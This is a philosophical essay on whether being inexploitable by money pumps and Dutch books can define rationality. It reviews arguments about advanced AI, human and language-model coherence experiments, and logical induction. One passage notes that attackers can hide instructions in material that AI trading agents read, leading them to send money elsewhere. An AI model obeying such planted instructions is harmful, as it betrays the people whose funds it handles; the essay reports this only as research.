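In expected utility theory, an agent gives every possible outcome a utility, weights each utility by its credence in that outcome, and picks the option with the largest total. The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that advanced AI systems will tend to behave this way, because systems that don't are open to exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version of the argument (Yudkowsky's own is more nuanced) with three premises:

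1. If an agent's preferences break an axiom of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those of the professor with three contracts. Independence means that if you prefer one prize to another, you also prefer a 10% chance of the first to a 10% chance of the second, as long as the other 90% is the same either way. A theorem shows that an agent who satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, however it actually makes its decisions.

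This version doesn't need a claim about what an agent ought to do. A preference here is just a disposition to choose one thing over another, and the second premise is a forecast about engineering. Developers work hard to make their systems capable, drop the ones that perform badly, and use AI to improve the next ones. If vulnerability to money pumps makes a system less capable, this process should remove the vulnerability, whether or not it is irrational.

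Some existing results are harder to use for prediction. Gustafsson's money pumps assume that the agent reasons backwards from the last offer, on the grounds that a rational agent would. Anyone using them to predict what AI systems will do has to show that those systems will reason that way. The dispute over completeness is partly about assumptions of this kind.

### Where the prediction fails

Bales rejects all three premises. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of something bad is worth taking for something better. Suppose an AI system prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to a disaster, but would rather have a sure $50 than any gamble between $100 and the disaster, however unlikely the disaster. Since it prefers $99.99 to $50, it also prefers $99.99 to any such gamble. So if it holds such a gamble, it will give up a cent of the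 $100 to remove the risk, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. This may be a poor bargain, but the system gets something for its cent and isn't certain to lose.

Bales thinks a capable system might well behave like this, for example if its designers made it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler who offered to prevent such suffering for £100 wouldn't necessarily succeed, because the system would have to consider whether another use of the £100 was more likely to prevent it. Someone who wants to keep the prediction can switch to a theory without the continuity axiom or adopt the axiom as a simplifying assumption.

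The second premise doesn't fit some successful institutions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Many boards decide by majority vote even though companies compete fiercely, so presumably either nobody exploits these cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. Bales doesn't consider the example decisive, and a board can protect itself by controlling which proposals come to a vote.

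An agent gains nothing from being immune to an exploiter who doesn't exist. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit the agent, and have something to trade. If the circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. As Bales acknowledges, ordinary events could lead an agent around a circle without any exploiter, but that is a reason to remove only the circular preferences that such events are likely to trigger.

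Coherence also does not protect against most of the ways people lose money. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and well-informed investors profit from those who know less. Attackers can exploit AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. In a test cited by *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, such attacks worked between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time against three frontier models. An agent with perfectly coherent prices could still obey a planted instruction to send its money elsewhere.

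Making a system immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about the stock market, where it might lose far more. A system that distinguishes enough possible states of the world would also need an impractical amount of computation to maximize expected utility exactly, or even to act as if it did.

An AI system that helps build its successor may also have a reason to pass on cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, and the original system, which prefers C, would see this as paying for something worse.

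The third premise fails because expected utility theory alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It may be the victim of a money pump, or it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and got what it wanted each time for a penny. If we can choose the utilities freely, we can describe anything an agent does as maximizing expected utility.

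Exploitation is hard to measure because a money pump has to leave its victim worse off by the victim's own preferences, and observers can't tell from the trades alone whether it did. Experimenters usually get around this by assuming that people prefer more money to less.

Bales is left with the weaker claim that efforts to make AI systems capable will push them towards being harder to exploit, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. They may then resemble expected utility maximizers in those situations, though perhaps not closely. To predict anything useful from this, we also need to know something about their goals, such as whether the goals are simple or whether they extend over long periods and large areas.

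### Do people lose money this way?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. Their search for money pumps found 107 articles, none of which contained a case of someone continually exploiting a person with circular preferences.

There was slightly more evidence about *preference reversals*, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In a classic pair, the first bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first but would ask more to sell the second.

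Suppose Mr B chooses the first of two bets over the second but prices the first at $3 and the second at $5. Ms A sells him the second for $5, gives him the first in exchange for it, and then buys the first back for $3. He now has no bet and is $2 poorer, and she can repeat the trades.

Of 1,036 articles on reversals and the principle they violate, only four tested whether people lost money when experimenters traded against their reversals. In one, a third of the choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after nine. In another, 52 of the 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In the third, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades when there was no limit on the number of trades. In the fourth, reversals became 39% less costly on average but no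 less frequent.

Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, and only one seemed worth pursuing. It was a study in which people placed imaginary bets as if two events happening together were more likely than one of them happening. An earlier study had found something similar with real money, but neither study tested whether people would keep making the mistake if someone exploited it.

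As Arkes and colleagues point out, a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful isn't evidence that it's harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may not have published studies that found none. The four trading experiments suggest that incoherence loses people money when someone exploits it, but that most people soon learn to avoid the loss. This fits Bales's weaker claim quite well. It also means that most of these people would meet a criterion like logical induction's, which doesn't count losses that stop.

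People can also lose out through bad decisions when nobody is betting against them, but there is less evidence that incoherence causes such losses. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how often the PSA test for it is wrong, and how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Arkes and colleagues also describe a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't.

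### Betting against language models

Language models are easier to test than people, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions in separate conversations. In these tests, researchers treat the model's stated probabilities as prices and calculate the guaranteed profit a hypothetical trader could make.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions from prediction markets and news stories. Each check has a few questions linked by one of ten rules, for example that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The trader can bet only on the questions in that check. The prices also move against the trader, which limits the profit.

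Suppose a model gives 0.50 for rain and 0.60 for no rain. The trader does best by trading until the prices reach about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about one cent whether or not it rains. If the model gives 0.89 and 0.01, the total is again ten points away from 1, but the trader earns nearly six cents, because errors near 0 and 1 lose more money in this market. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of a cent or more as a failure. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks.

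Models that were harder to exploit generally made better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average of the squared penalties that de Finetti used, where lower is better. The correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlation varied widely by rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities it was 0.92 and 0.71, but for negation it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the connection may exist because better models do better at most things.

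In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) let the trader combine bets on all the questions at once. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked for the probability of every range and combination of ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. They then computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of $1. This profit is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent.

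In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each range, sells a third of a ticket on the combination, and makes 1.1 cents.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by exploitability and accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned about the period during training, which could have improved their accuracy, but their incoherence would still harm them in a market.

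The profit also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. It almost disappeared when they gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions together. Adding an irrelevant remark to a question, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, usually increased the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical when the researchers repeated a question five times.

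So it matters whether a model's answers in different conversations count as the opinions of one agent. If they don't, a trader who exploits the differences is like the bookmaker in Christensen's example who bets against both the husband and the wife. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, therefore test for Dutch books both across separate conversations and within one. They treat the test within one conversation as weaker, since it shows only whether a model can stay coherent in a single context.

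Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, explains why a model might be coherent in each conversation but not across them. Suppose half of its training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after an informal one. A trader can then buy a ticket on the claim for 20 cents, sell one for 80 cents, and keep the 60-cent difference.

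In the training text, a formal style does make the first author more likely, so the model's response to style is consistent with its evidence. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, the trader's profit indicates a defect in the model only if whoever deploys it has decided that the two wordings express the same question.

### Money pumps for a model's choices

Researchers have done less to measure the exploitation of models' choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) surveys recent tests. In 2025 Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observed that traders could exploit models' circular preferences with money pumps and their probabilities with Dutch books. In 2026 Tak and colleagues found that models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but much less often when they reasoned at greater length.

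Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. Suppose a model says someone would pay $30 for a lamp, $50 for a jacket, and $35 to exchange the lamp for the jacket. The exchange should be worth only $20, the difference between the two prices. A trader who could deal at these prices would sell the lamp for $30, exchange it for the jacket for $35 and buy the jacket back for $50, making $15. Ford and colleagues measured how far each model's answers were from those of the best-fitting utility function, rather than simulating such a trader, and concluded that no single utility function could represent the answers faithfully.

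Andrews recommends a test based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases at changing prices. Suppose an agent has $9 to spend. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys four apples and one loaf. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys one apple and four loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $6, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. Afriat proved that some utility function explains a set of purchases exactly when the purchases contain no contradictions of this kind, including those that involve a chain of more than two baskets.

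Economists measure the size of a contradiction by how far the budgets must shrink to remove it. Here they must shrink to two thirds, since $6 is two thirds of $9, so the agent scores about 0.67 out of 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study, higher than people in similar experiments, though the study offered only two goods at a time.

A high score doesn't show that the choices are good. Andrews cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Later tests have cast doubt on how coherent those goals are.

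### Does making a model harder to exploit improve it?

Andrews proposes using these measures in training as well as testing. Developers would ask a model many made-up questions about probabilities and purchases, then penalize it for the size of the best Dutch book or for the gap between its purchasing score and 1. Human experts wouldn't need to supply correct answers, because the contradictions are in the model's own answers. *Revealed Rationality* contains no training experiments, and Andrews warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

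Paleka and colleagues tried a method that takes fewer resources, adjusting a model's forecasts after it makes them. Their program asks the model several related questions, works out the trader's best bets, and replaces the forecasts with the prices those bets lead to. This made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the rules the program corrected for, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

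That is compatible with de Finetti's result about squared penalties, in which some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one, because the improvement can be tiny and applies only to the total penalty. If someone replaces forecasts of 0.60 for both rain and no rain with 0.50 for each, and it rains, the penalty for the rain forecast alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so anyone who asked only about rain gets a worse answer.

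Improving accuracy may increase coherence more reliably than improving coherence increases accuracy. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, the arbitrage profits measured by Paleka and colleagues' tests fell, although the training didn't target consistency.

Dragonevskiy trained models against a trader and used the trader's profit to define how well a model understands the words in a question. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement asked in two formats. Dragonevskiy first trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions and penalized it for the trader's profits. The profits fell sharply, but two of the four runs went wrong. A model can avoid losing to the trader by giving every statement a probability of 0.50, or by giving extreme probabilities that are consistent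 with each other but unrelated to the truth.

A second experiment added a squared penalty for errors on statements known to be true or false. The table gives the trader's guaranteed profit per dollar staked, as a median for negations and an average for the two formats.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from two formats | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents | 55% |
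| Facts only | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents | 83% |
| Facts and trader | 0.3 cents | 4.3 cents | 79% |
| Facts, trader and squared penalty | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents | 85% |

The third row comes from the first experiment, where training on facts alone gave 86% correct, so the trader there made the model more coherent but less accurate. With the squared penalty, accuracy recovered to 85%, about the same as training on facts alone given the variation between runs. The squared penalty without the trader also reduced the profit from negations, to 11.8 cents, but not the profit from the two formats. The trader therefore made the model more consistent across formats without clearly making it more accurate.

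The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four ended with only 51% of facts right. Even before training, this model had looked almost perfectly coherent on Dragonevskiy's first measure, the median profit over several kinds of bet. But it gave nearly all its answers with close to complete confidence, which can look coherent even when the answers are wrong. When Dragonevskiy looked at topics separately, the trader made almost nothing on capital cities but typically more than 40 cents per dollar on mountain heights and river lengths.

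## Can "inexploitable" replace "rational" with nothing lost?

Hardly anyone would call a language model rational because it withstands a trader with extreme probabilities that are consistent but unrelated to the truth. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Someone who says that an agent is rational if and only if no trader in some class can exploit it might mean any of four things:

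- The word "rational" already means this.
- The word means something else, but rationality has turned out to be this property, as water turned out to be H₂O.
- The ordinary concept of rationality is too confused to be useful, and people would do better with this one.
- Anyone who doesn't want to lose to such traders should have prices that withstand them.

### What the word means

G. E. Moore thought that nobody could define "good", and *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), gives a test for proposed definitions. Someone might define a good thing as one we desire to desire. Even if we desire to desire A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and this question is as easy to understand as whether A is good. If the definition were right, the question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", but nobody who asks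 it has anything so complicated in mind. Moore concluded that "good" and "what we desire to desire" express two different notions, even if they always apply to the same things. Philosophers call this the *open-question argument*.

Suppose Mr B has a credence of 0.95 that his neighbour's cat controls the stock market, though in years of watching it he has only seen it eat and sleep. All his prices are coherent, so nobody can exploit him. Is his belief reasonable? Most people will say no, and even someone who says yes will see that it is a real question. If "reasonable" meant "inexploitable", we would only be asking whether an inexploitable agent is inexploitable.

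The question remains open if we switch to the traders of logical induction. A reasoner could price every sentence at zero for a billion days and then post the prices of a logical inductor. No efficient trader exploits it, because mispricing on any finite number of days doesn't violate the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues. We can accept this and still ask whether it was reasonable to give no credence to "1 + 1 = 2" on day 500.

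A defender could limit the claim to structural rationality, which requires only that an agent's attitudes fit together. But an agent with separate buying and selling prices can value the same trade in two ways without giving Ms A a profit. So one can say without contradiction that such an agent is inexploitable and that its attitudes don't fit together.

Moore's test may rule out correct definitions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports the objection that it depends on the "paradox of analysis". A definition that fully captured a concept would look trivial, so any definition that tells people something new will seem to leave a question open. Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, avoids this problem by asking whether a person who rejects the definition must be confused. Someone who denies that Joe is an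 uncle because his sibling's only child is a girl doesn't know what an uncle is. If a bachelor is just an unmarried man, someone who denies that the pope is a bachelor makes the same kind of mistake, although the right definition is less obvious. But two people can disagree about whether malicious pleasure is good in itself without either of them misunderstanding "good".

Heathwood thinks this test refutes definitions of "good" in descriptive terms but not definitions of "reasonable". Suppose a belief is reasonable exactly when it is likely to be true given the person's evidence. Sally sees wet streets and agrees that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but she denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe it. She sounds as confused as the person who misunderstands "uncle". *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity*, a reply to Heathwood's earlier work, defends philosophers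 who treat moral and epistemic facts alike and also accept Moore's argument.

In Heathwood's example, "likely" may not be purely descriptive. If it means something like "worth being confident of", Sally is confused, but the definition contains a norm. If it means only that rain has preceded most wet streets in the past, she can accept that and still ask what it has to do with this morning.

Either way, inexploitability fails Heathwood's test. Someone who says "Nobody can make a Dutch book against Mr B, but his belief about the cat is unreasonable" doesn't sound confused. Mr B's evidence doesn't support his belief, and coherence, unlike Heathwood's definition, doesn't take that support into account.

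Even a correct analysis of "rational" wouldn't explain why anyone should care about being rational. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, borrows an example from Stephen Stich about a culture that reasons differently from ours and has a different standard for calling beliefs justified. Their reasoning meets their standard about as well as ours meets ours. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide how to reason. Similarly, one community might call people rational if they withstand every finite set of bets, and another if they withstand every single bet. Someone who fully understands both uses of the word still has to choose which standard to meet, if either.

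### A discovered identity

Water is H₂O, but nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "water", and in 1700 it was still an open question whether water was a compound. So an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same property. Heathwood therefore applies Moore's argument only to reductions that are supposed to be true by virtue of meaning.

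But a discovery requires evidence. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O because the samples they already called water turned out to be mostly H₂O. Here the samples would be the people we already call rational, and nearly all of them are incoherent. Nearly all, including the best mathematicians, would lose to a bookmaker who had worked out a logical truth that they hadn't. Mr B is coherent, but we wouldn't call him rational, because he believes that a cat runs the stock market.

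Logical induction tolerates ignorance, so it might seem a better candidate, but any finite record of someone's prices is compatible with both passing and failing its test. It is therefore hard to see how we could find out whether the people we call rational pass. Each combination of exploiters and rules also defines a different inexploitability property, and at most one of these can be the property we were calling rationality all along.

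Even if rationality could be identified with inexploitability, that would not get rid of norms. If people have reason to be rational, and rationality is a property of their prices, they have reason to give their prices that property. Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, points out that Moore held both that "good" can't be defined and that a thing's goodness follows from its natural properties. Kim thinks the theory of knowledge should likewise look for purely descriptive conditions under which a belief is justified. Descartes offered one, roughly that an attentive mind can't doubt the belief or the steps leading to it. This condition is psychological and contains no "ought", but Descartes used it to decide what he ought to believe. People could use the logical induction criterion in the same way, so the absence of "ought" from the criterion is weak evidence that the theory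 does without norms.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a "new open question" about every kind of ought, including epistemic ones, and treats the underlying problem as one about action rather than truth or reference. If someone proved to Mr B that rationality just is inexploitability by some class of traders, he could accept the proof and still wonder whether to change his prices.

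### A better concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. For example, people once called almost any animal that lived in water a fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them state more general truths. The fact that the old word covered whales doesn't count against the new concept. Carnap wanted a replacement to be exact, fruitful, fairly simple and similar enough to the original.

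In *Epistemic Engineering*, Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019) compares philosophers who work this way to engineers. The philosophers list what they want from a concept and try to design one that fits. If no concept can logically meet every requirement, they relax the requirements and try again.

Logical induction fits this description well. Garrabrant and colleagues list what to expect of a "good reasoner." One requirement is that a program can carry out the method, or at least approximate it, which excludes an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and others. Another is Bayes' theorem. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could satisfy it fully and also be coherent, so Garrabrant and colleagues ask for approximate agreement with it.

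If the definition is an explication, Mr B's cat doesn't refute it. The case shows one drawback of the new concept, which may be acceptable if the concept serves enough of the old one's purposes.

Quine proposed a more drastic replacement in 1969. He argued that nobody can deduce science from sensory experience, and suggested studying how people actually get from sensory stimulation to their theories of the world. In *What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?*, Kornblith uses the term "replacement thesis" for the view that such psychological questions may replace the traditional ones.

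Kim objects that this changes the subject. How light on a creature's retina causes a belief depends on its nervous system and will differ between species, but how strongly the evidence supports that belief shouldn't depend on the species. Kim also asks why, if philosophers can't study justification, they should turn to psychology rather than to hydrodynamics or ornithology.

We need a reason to study reasoners that traders can't exploit rather than, say, reasoners whose prices all have an even number of digits. The natural reason is that good reasoners are hard to cheat, which relies on the old concept of rationality. I don't think this is a problem for an explication. Zoologists also started from the everyday concept of a fish when they defined a more precise one, and could then do without the everyday concept.

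*Naturalism and Rationality* considers the related complaint that Quine never takes on the sceptic. It suggests he would reply that if epistemology must do that, his programme isn't epistemology and is no worse for it. Someone who replaces "rational" with "inexploitable" can reply in the same way, but they must then give up the old word's authority along with its meaning. If they call Mr B irrational, they mean only that he can be exploited, so they can't expect him to be ashamed as if they had used the word in its old sense.

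Kim also argues that a science of belief can't leave norms out. To work out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that their beliefs mostly make sense together, and keep judging which beliefs would be reasonable for them to hold. Kim poses a dilemma for theories that try to avoid this by replacing beliefs with brain states. Either the states stand for beliefs, and the problem of interpretation comes back, or they don't, and it is unclear what the theory has to do with knowledge. A theory of inexploitable prices may face the same dilemma, even though anyone can read a program's prices off a screen.

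The first horn seems less serious to me than Kim thinks. A codebreaker may assume a message is in grammatical German and test every guess against German grammar without believing that anyone ought to write grammatically. An interpreter could use standards of rationality in the same way.

### Advice for people who want to keep their money

Quine later denied that he had abandoned norms. In a 1986 passage that Kornblith quotes, he calls normative epistemology "a branch of engineering" that serves the goal of truth or prediction. He adds that the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", which means roughly that only factual questions remain once someone has named the goal. Chen, in *Quine’s naturalism*, argues that the charge that Quine left out norms comes largely from misreading him. Nuhlíček (2023), in *Quine and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, considers two answers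 to the suspicion that Quine derives norms from facts. One is that he does, but any naturalized epistemology must. The other is that his norms come from the goal, which is external.

*Epistemology as Engineering?* (2006) gives the example of functional MRI, which researchers use to find where the brain is processing information. The brain does this with electrical signals, but functional MRI measures blood flow. When scientists measured both at once, blood flow matched the signals entering an area and the processing inside it, but not the signals leaving it. So researchers should use functional MRI if they want to locate processing, but not if they want to locate outgoing signals. Similarly, if you don't want Ms A to have a sure profit, you should make your prices for rain and no rain add up to 1.

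*Epistemology as Engineering?* distinguishes seven versions of the complaint that a science of knowledge can't be normative, and finds that Quine's comparison of epistemology to engineering answers only the four least sophisticated. The comparison shows that science can evaluate and advise relative to a goal, but not that the goal is worth having. Scientists might equally advise heroin users that they will enjoy the drug more with friends, without showing that heroin is worth taking. Quine also seems to think that epistemology needs only this kind of advice, and his only apparent reason is that naturalized epistemology can't provide any other.

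Kornblith tries to find a goal that nobody can reject. People's desires vary too much for them all to share one, so he asks what someone needs if they want anything at all. Suppose you want to be happy and are choosing between two toasters. If your mind produces whatever beliefs make you happiest, you may well end up with pleasant but false beliefs about the toasters and buy the worse one. To get what you want, you need true beliefs about what each toaster does and what you like, and you need to get the arithmetic right. So whatever people care about, they have a practical reason to want ways of thinking that lead to the truth.

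The argument is a good one, but it supports accuracy, which isn't the same as being inexploitable. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten. Dana prices rain at $0.90 and no rain at $0.12, while Mr B prices them at $0.10 and $0.90. Ms A can make a sure two cents a day from Dana and can't make a Dutch book against Mr B. But Dana takes an umbrella and Mr B gets wet. (He will also lose an average of 80 cents a day to anyone who buys a rain ticket from him.)

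Kornblith's argument supports logical induction more strongly, because a logical inductor learns frequencies and anticipates theorems. But he adds that a perfectly accurate system would have little value if it couldn't answer in time. Nobody can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become accurate.

### Does the advice still contain a norm?

"If you want this, do that" seems to assume that people ought to take the means to their ends. Feldbacher-Escamilla writes the assumption out as a separate principle. If A is an epistemic end, and B is a necessary or adequate means to it, then B is an epistemic end too:

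(OA and (□(A → B) or □(B → A))) → OB

Here OA means that A is an epistemic end, □(A → B) means that B is necessary for A, and □(B → A) means that B is an adequate means to A, by which Feldbacher-Escamilla means the best one available. Let A be withstanding every finite set of bets and B be obeying the laws of probability. The Dutch book theorem and its converse establish that A holds if and only if B does, but they don't establish OA or the principle that leads from OA to OB.

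The naturalist replies that we can drop the principle and keep the facts. *Epistemology as Engineering?* observes that hammers make bad airfoils for purely causal reasons, even if nobody ever tries to fly with one. Similarly, "you should make your prices add up to 1 if you don't want to lose to Ms A" can be shorthand for "if your prices don't add up to 1, Ms A can take your money". Someone who hears this and wants to keep their money will probably change their prices because of that desire, without needing a further norm.

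I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves the definition unable to cover someone who knowingly acts against his own ends. Suppose Mr B wants to keep his money, knows that buying both rain tickets at $0.60 will lose him $0.20, and buys them anyway. People would normally call this irrational. But if the advice only states which actions lead to which results, he hasn't gone against it, because he agrees with all of it. Showing that people who ignore their own ends are exploitable in some further way would raise the same question about the further loss, because he could accept that too and carry on.

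### What someone who believes in no norms can keep

An *error theorist* about norms holds that there are no facts about what anyone ought to do or has reason to believe, so all claims that imply such facts are false. On Heathwood's view of "reasonable", by contrast, there are such facts, but they can be described in other terms. Few people are error theorists. Heathwood notes that people rarely doubt whether anything is really wrong, and even more rarely doubt whether any belief is more reasonable than another. A familiar objection is that error theorists can have no reason to believe their own theory. They can accept this, since a theory may be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

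An error theorist can keep every theorem in this field, because a proof is valid when its conclusion can't be false while its premises are true, and that isn't a normative matter. They can also keep predictions, such as Bales's about which weaknesses developers will remove from AI systems. They can keep specifications too, since an engineer who asks for a program that no efficient trader can exploit is expressing a want, and can reject a program that fails without making a normative judgment about it.

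Error theorists can even change people's minds by telling them about losses they would rather avoid. But suppose Mr B understands that he will lose $0.20 a day and says he doesn't mind. Error theorists can dislike his attitude or refuse to lend him money, but they can't say he is making a mistake. The definition doesn't help them, because calling him exploitable only repeats what he has already admitted.

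### Which reading each author needs

Garrabrant and colleagues write that they define a sense in which traders can exploit "markets that have irrational beliefs". If "irrational" just meant "exploitable", this would mean only that traders can exploit exploitable markets. They must be using the word in an earlier sense, in which being exploitable is a sign of irrationality. They also write that their criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under deductive limits. "What it means" suggests an analysis, but "a portion" shows that they don't claim a complete one. They support the criterion with the analogy to Dutch books and the number of desirable properties that follow from it alone. These are reasons to accept it as an explication, because they concern how similar the new concept is to the old one and how much it achieves. Judging the similarity requires a view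 about what good reasoners do, although the proofs don't require one.

Oesterheld and colleagues need their criterion to be read both as advice for earning rewards and as an explication of rationality. They complain that an agent can minimize regret by earning as little as possible. This complaint depends only on the goal of earning rewards, so here the criterion works as advice. They also find it odd to require a rational agent to randomize, and there they are comparing their criterion with an ordinary idea of rationality, as someone offering an explication would.

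Nau's warning about pickpockets is advice for people who care about losing money. It can't be an analysis of "rational", because Nau grants that the word means more than "consistent". De Finetti avoided much of the difficulty by defining only coherence. Andrews wants to train language models to be coherent, and needs only a specification for that.

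## Can the exploiters be chosen without a judgement about good reasoning?

Logical induction is a useful test case because Garrabrant and colleagues explain most of the choices behind it. They admit only traders that run in polynomial time, exclude those that switch abruptly from buying to selling, and value shares only in worlds that obey classical logic. If someone with no views about good reasoning could accept all these choices, the definition would contain no hidden norm.

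### Polynomial time and continuous orders

Garrabrant and colleagues write that their framework does not depend on polynomial time. If traders had to finish within about n² steps on day n, the reasoner would face fewer of them, so it could run faster but would learn less. They chose polynomial time for its convenient closure properties, meaning that combining polynomial-time programs tends to give another polynomial-time program. Suppose a trader runs a program that takes n² steps and passes the result, which may be n² symbols long, to a second program whose running time is the square of its input's length. The total can reach about n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial but exceeds an n² limit.

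The polynomial-time limit on traders has little to do with how fast a practical reasoner has to be. A trader that takes n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, although on day 10 it would need 10^100 steps, more than any computer could carry out. The limit also excludes a trader that takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which needs only about a thousand on day 10,000.

Which traders are convenient for a proof depends on what one wants to prove. The same algorithm would work with linear-time traders, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that its prices would lack some of the desirable properties. Someone who didn't care about those properties would have less reason to prefer polynomial-time traders.

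The reason for the continuity rule is purely mathematical. Without it, no prices could withstand a trader who bets on χ, the sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below $0.50. Other rules would also solve this problem. One rule would let a trader submit a range of acceptable orders instead of a single one. A trader who buys a share of χ below $0.50 and sells one above it would then accept any order between those two at exactly $0.50, so the reasoner could post that price and trade nothing. Another rule would hide the reasoner's prices and let traders draw samples, so that a sentence priced at $0.80 comes up "true" 80% of the time. Each rule admits slightly different traders, and no view about good reasoning is a basis for choosing between them.

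### Which logic the worlds obey

Garrabrant and colleagues consider only worlds in which each sentence is either true or false, and this forces the prices of S and "not S" to add up to $1 in the limit. Abram Demski therefore objects in *Market Logic I* that the theory can't give classical logic or probability any normative support. People who doubt that every statement is true or false have no reason to fear a trader who buys both shares for less than $1 in total.

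The intuitionistic version of the theory is unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat. In that version, S might cost $0.50, "not S" $0.30, and "S or not S" $0.80. Assuming "S or not S" then recovers classical probabilities, because dividing the first two prices by the third gives 0.625 for S and 0.375 for "not S", which add up to 1.

Demski also tries to describe a market that favours no logic, and *market logic ii* works out which logic it produces. The goods in this market can be anything with a price between $0 and $1, and nobody has to declare any of them true. A single dealer handles every trade and takes no risks. One good implies another if the dealer will always give the first in exchange for the second, whatever the prices. For example, the dealer will always give a ticket on "rain after a cloudy morning" in exchange for a ticket on "rain". To bet against a good, a trader sets aside $1 and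 owes the good. This position is worth $1 minus the good's price and serves as the logic's "not".

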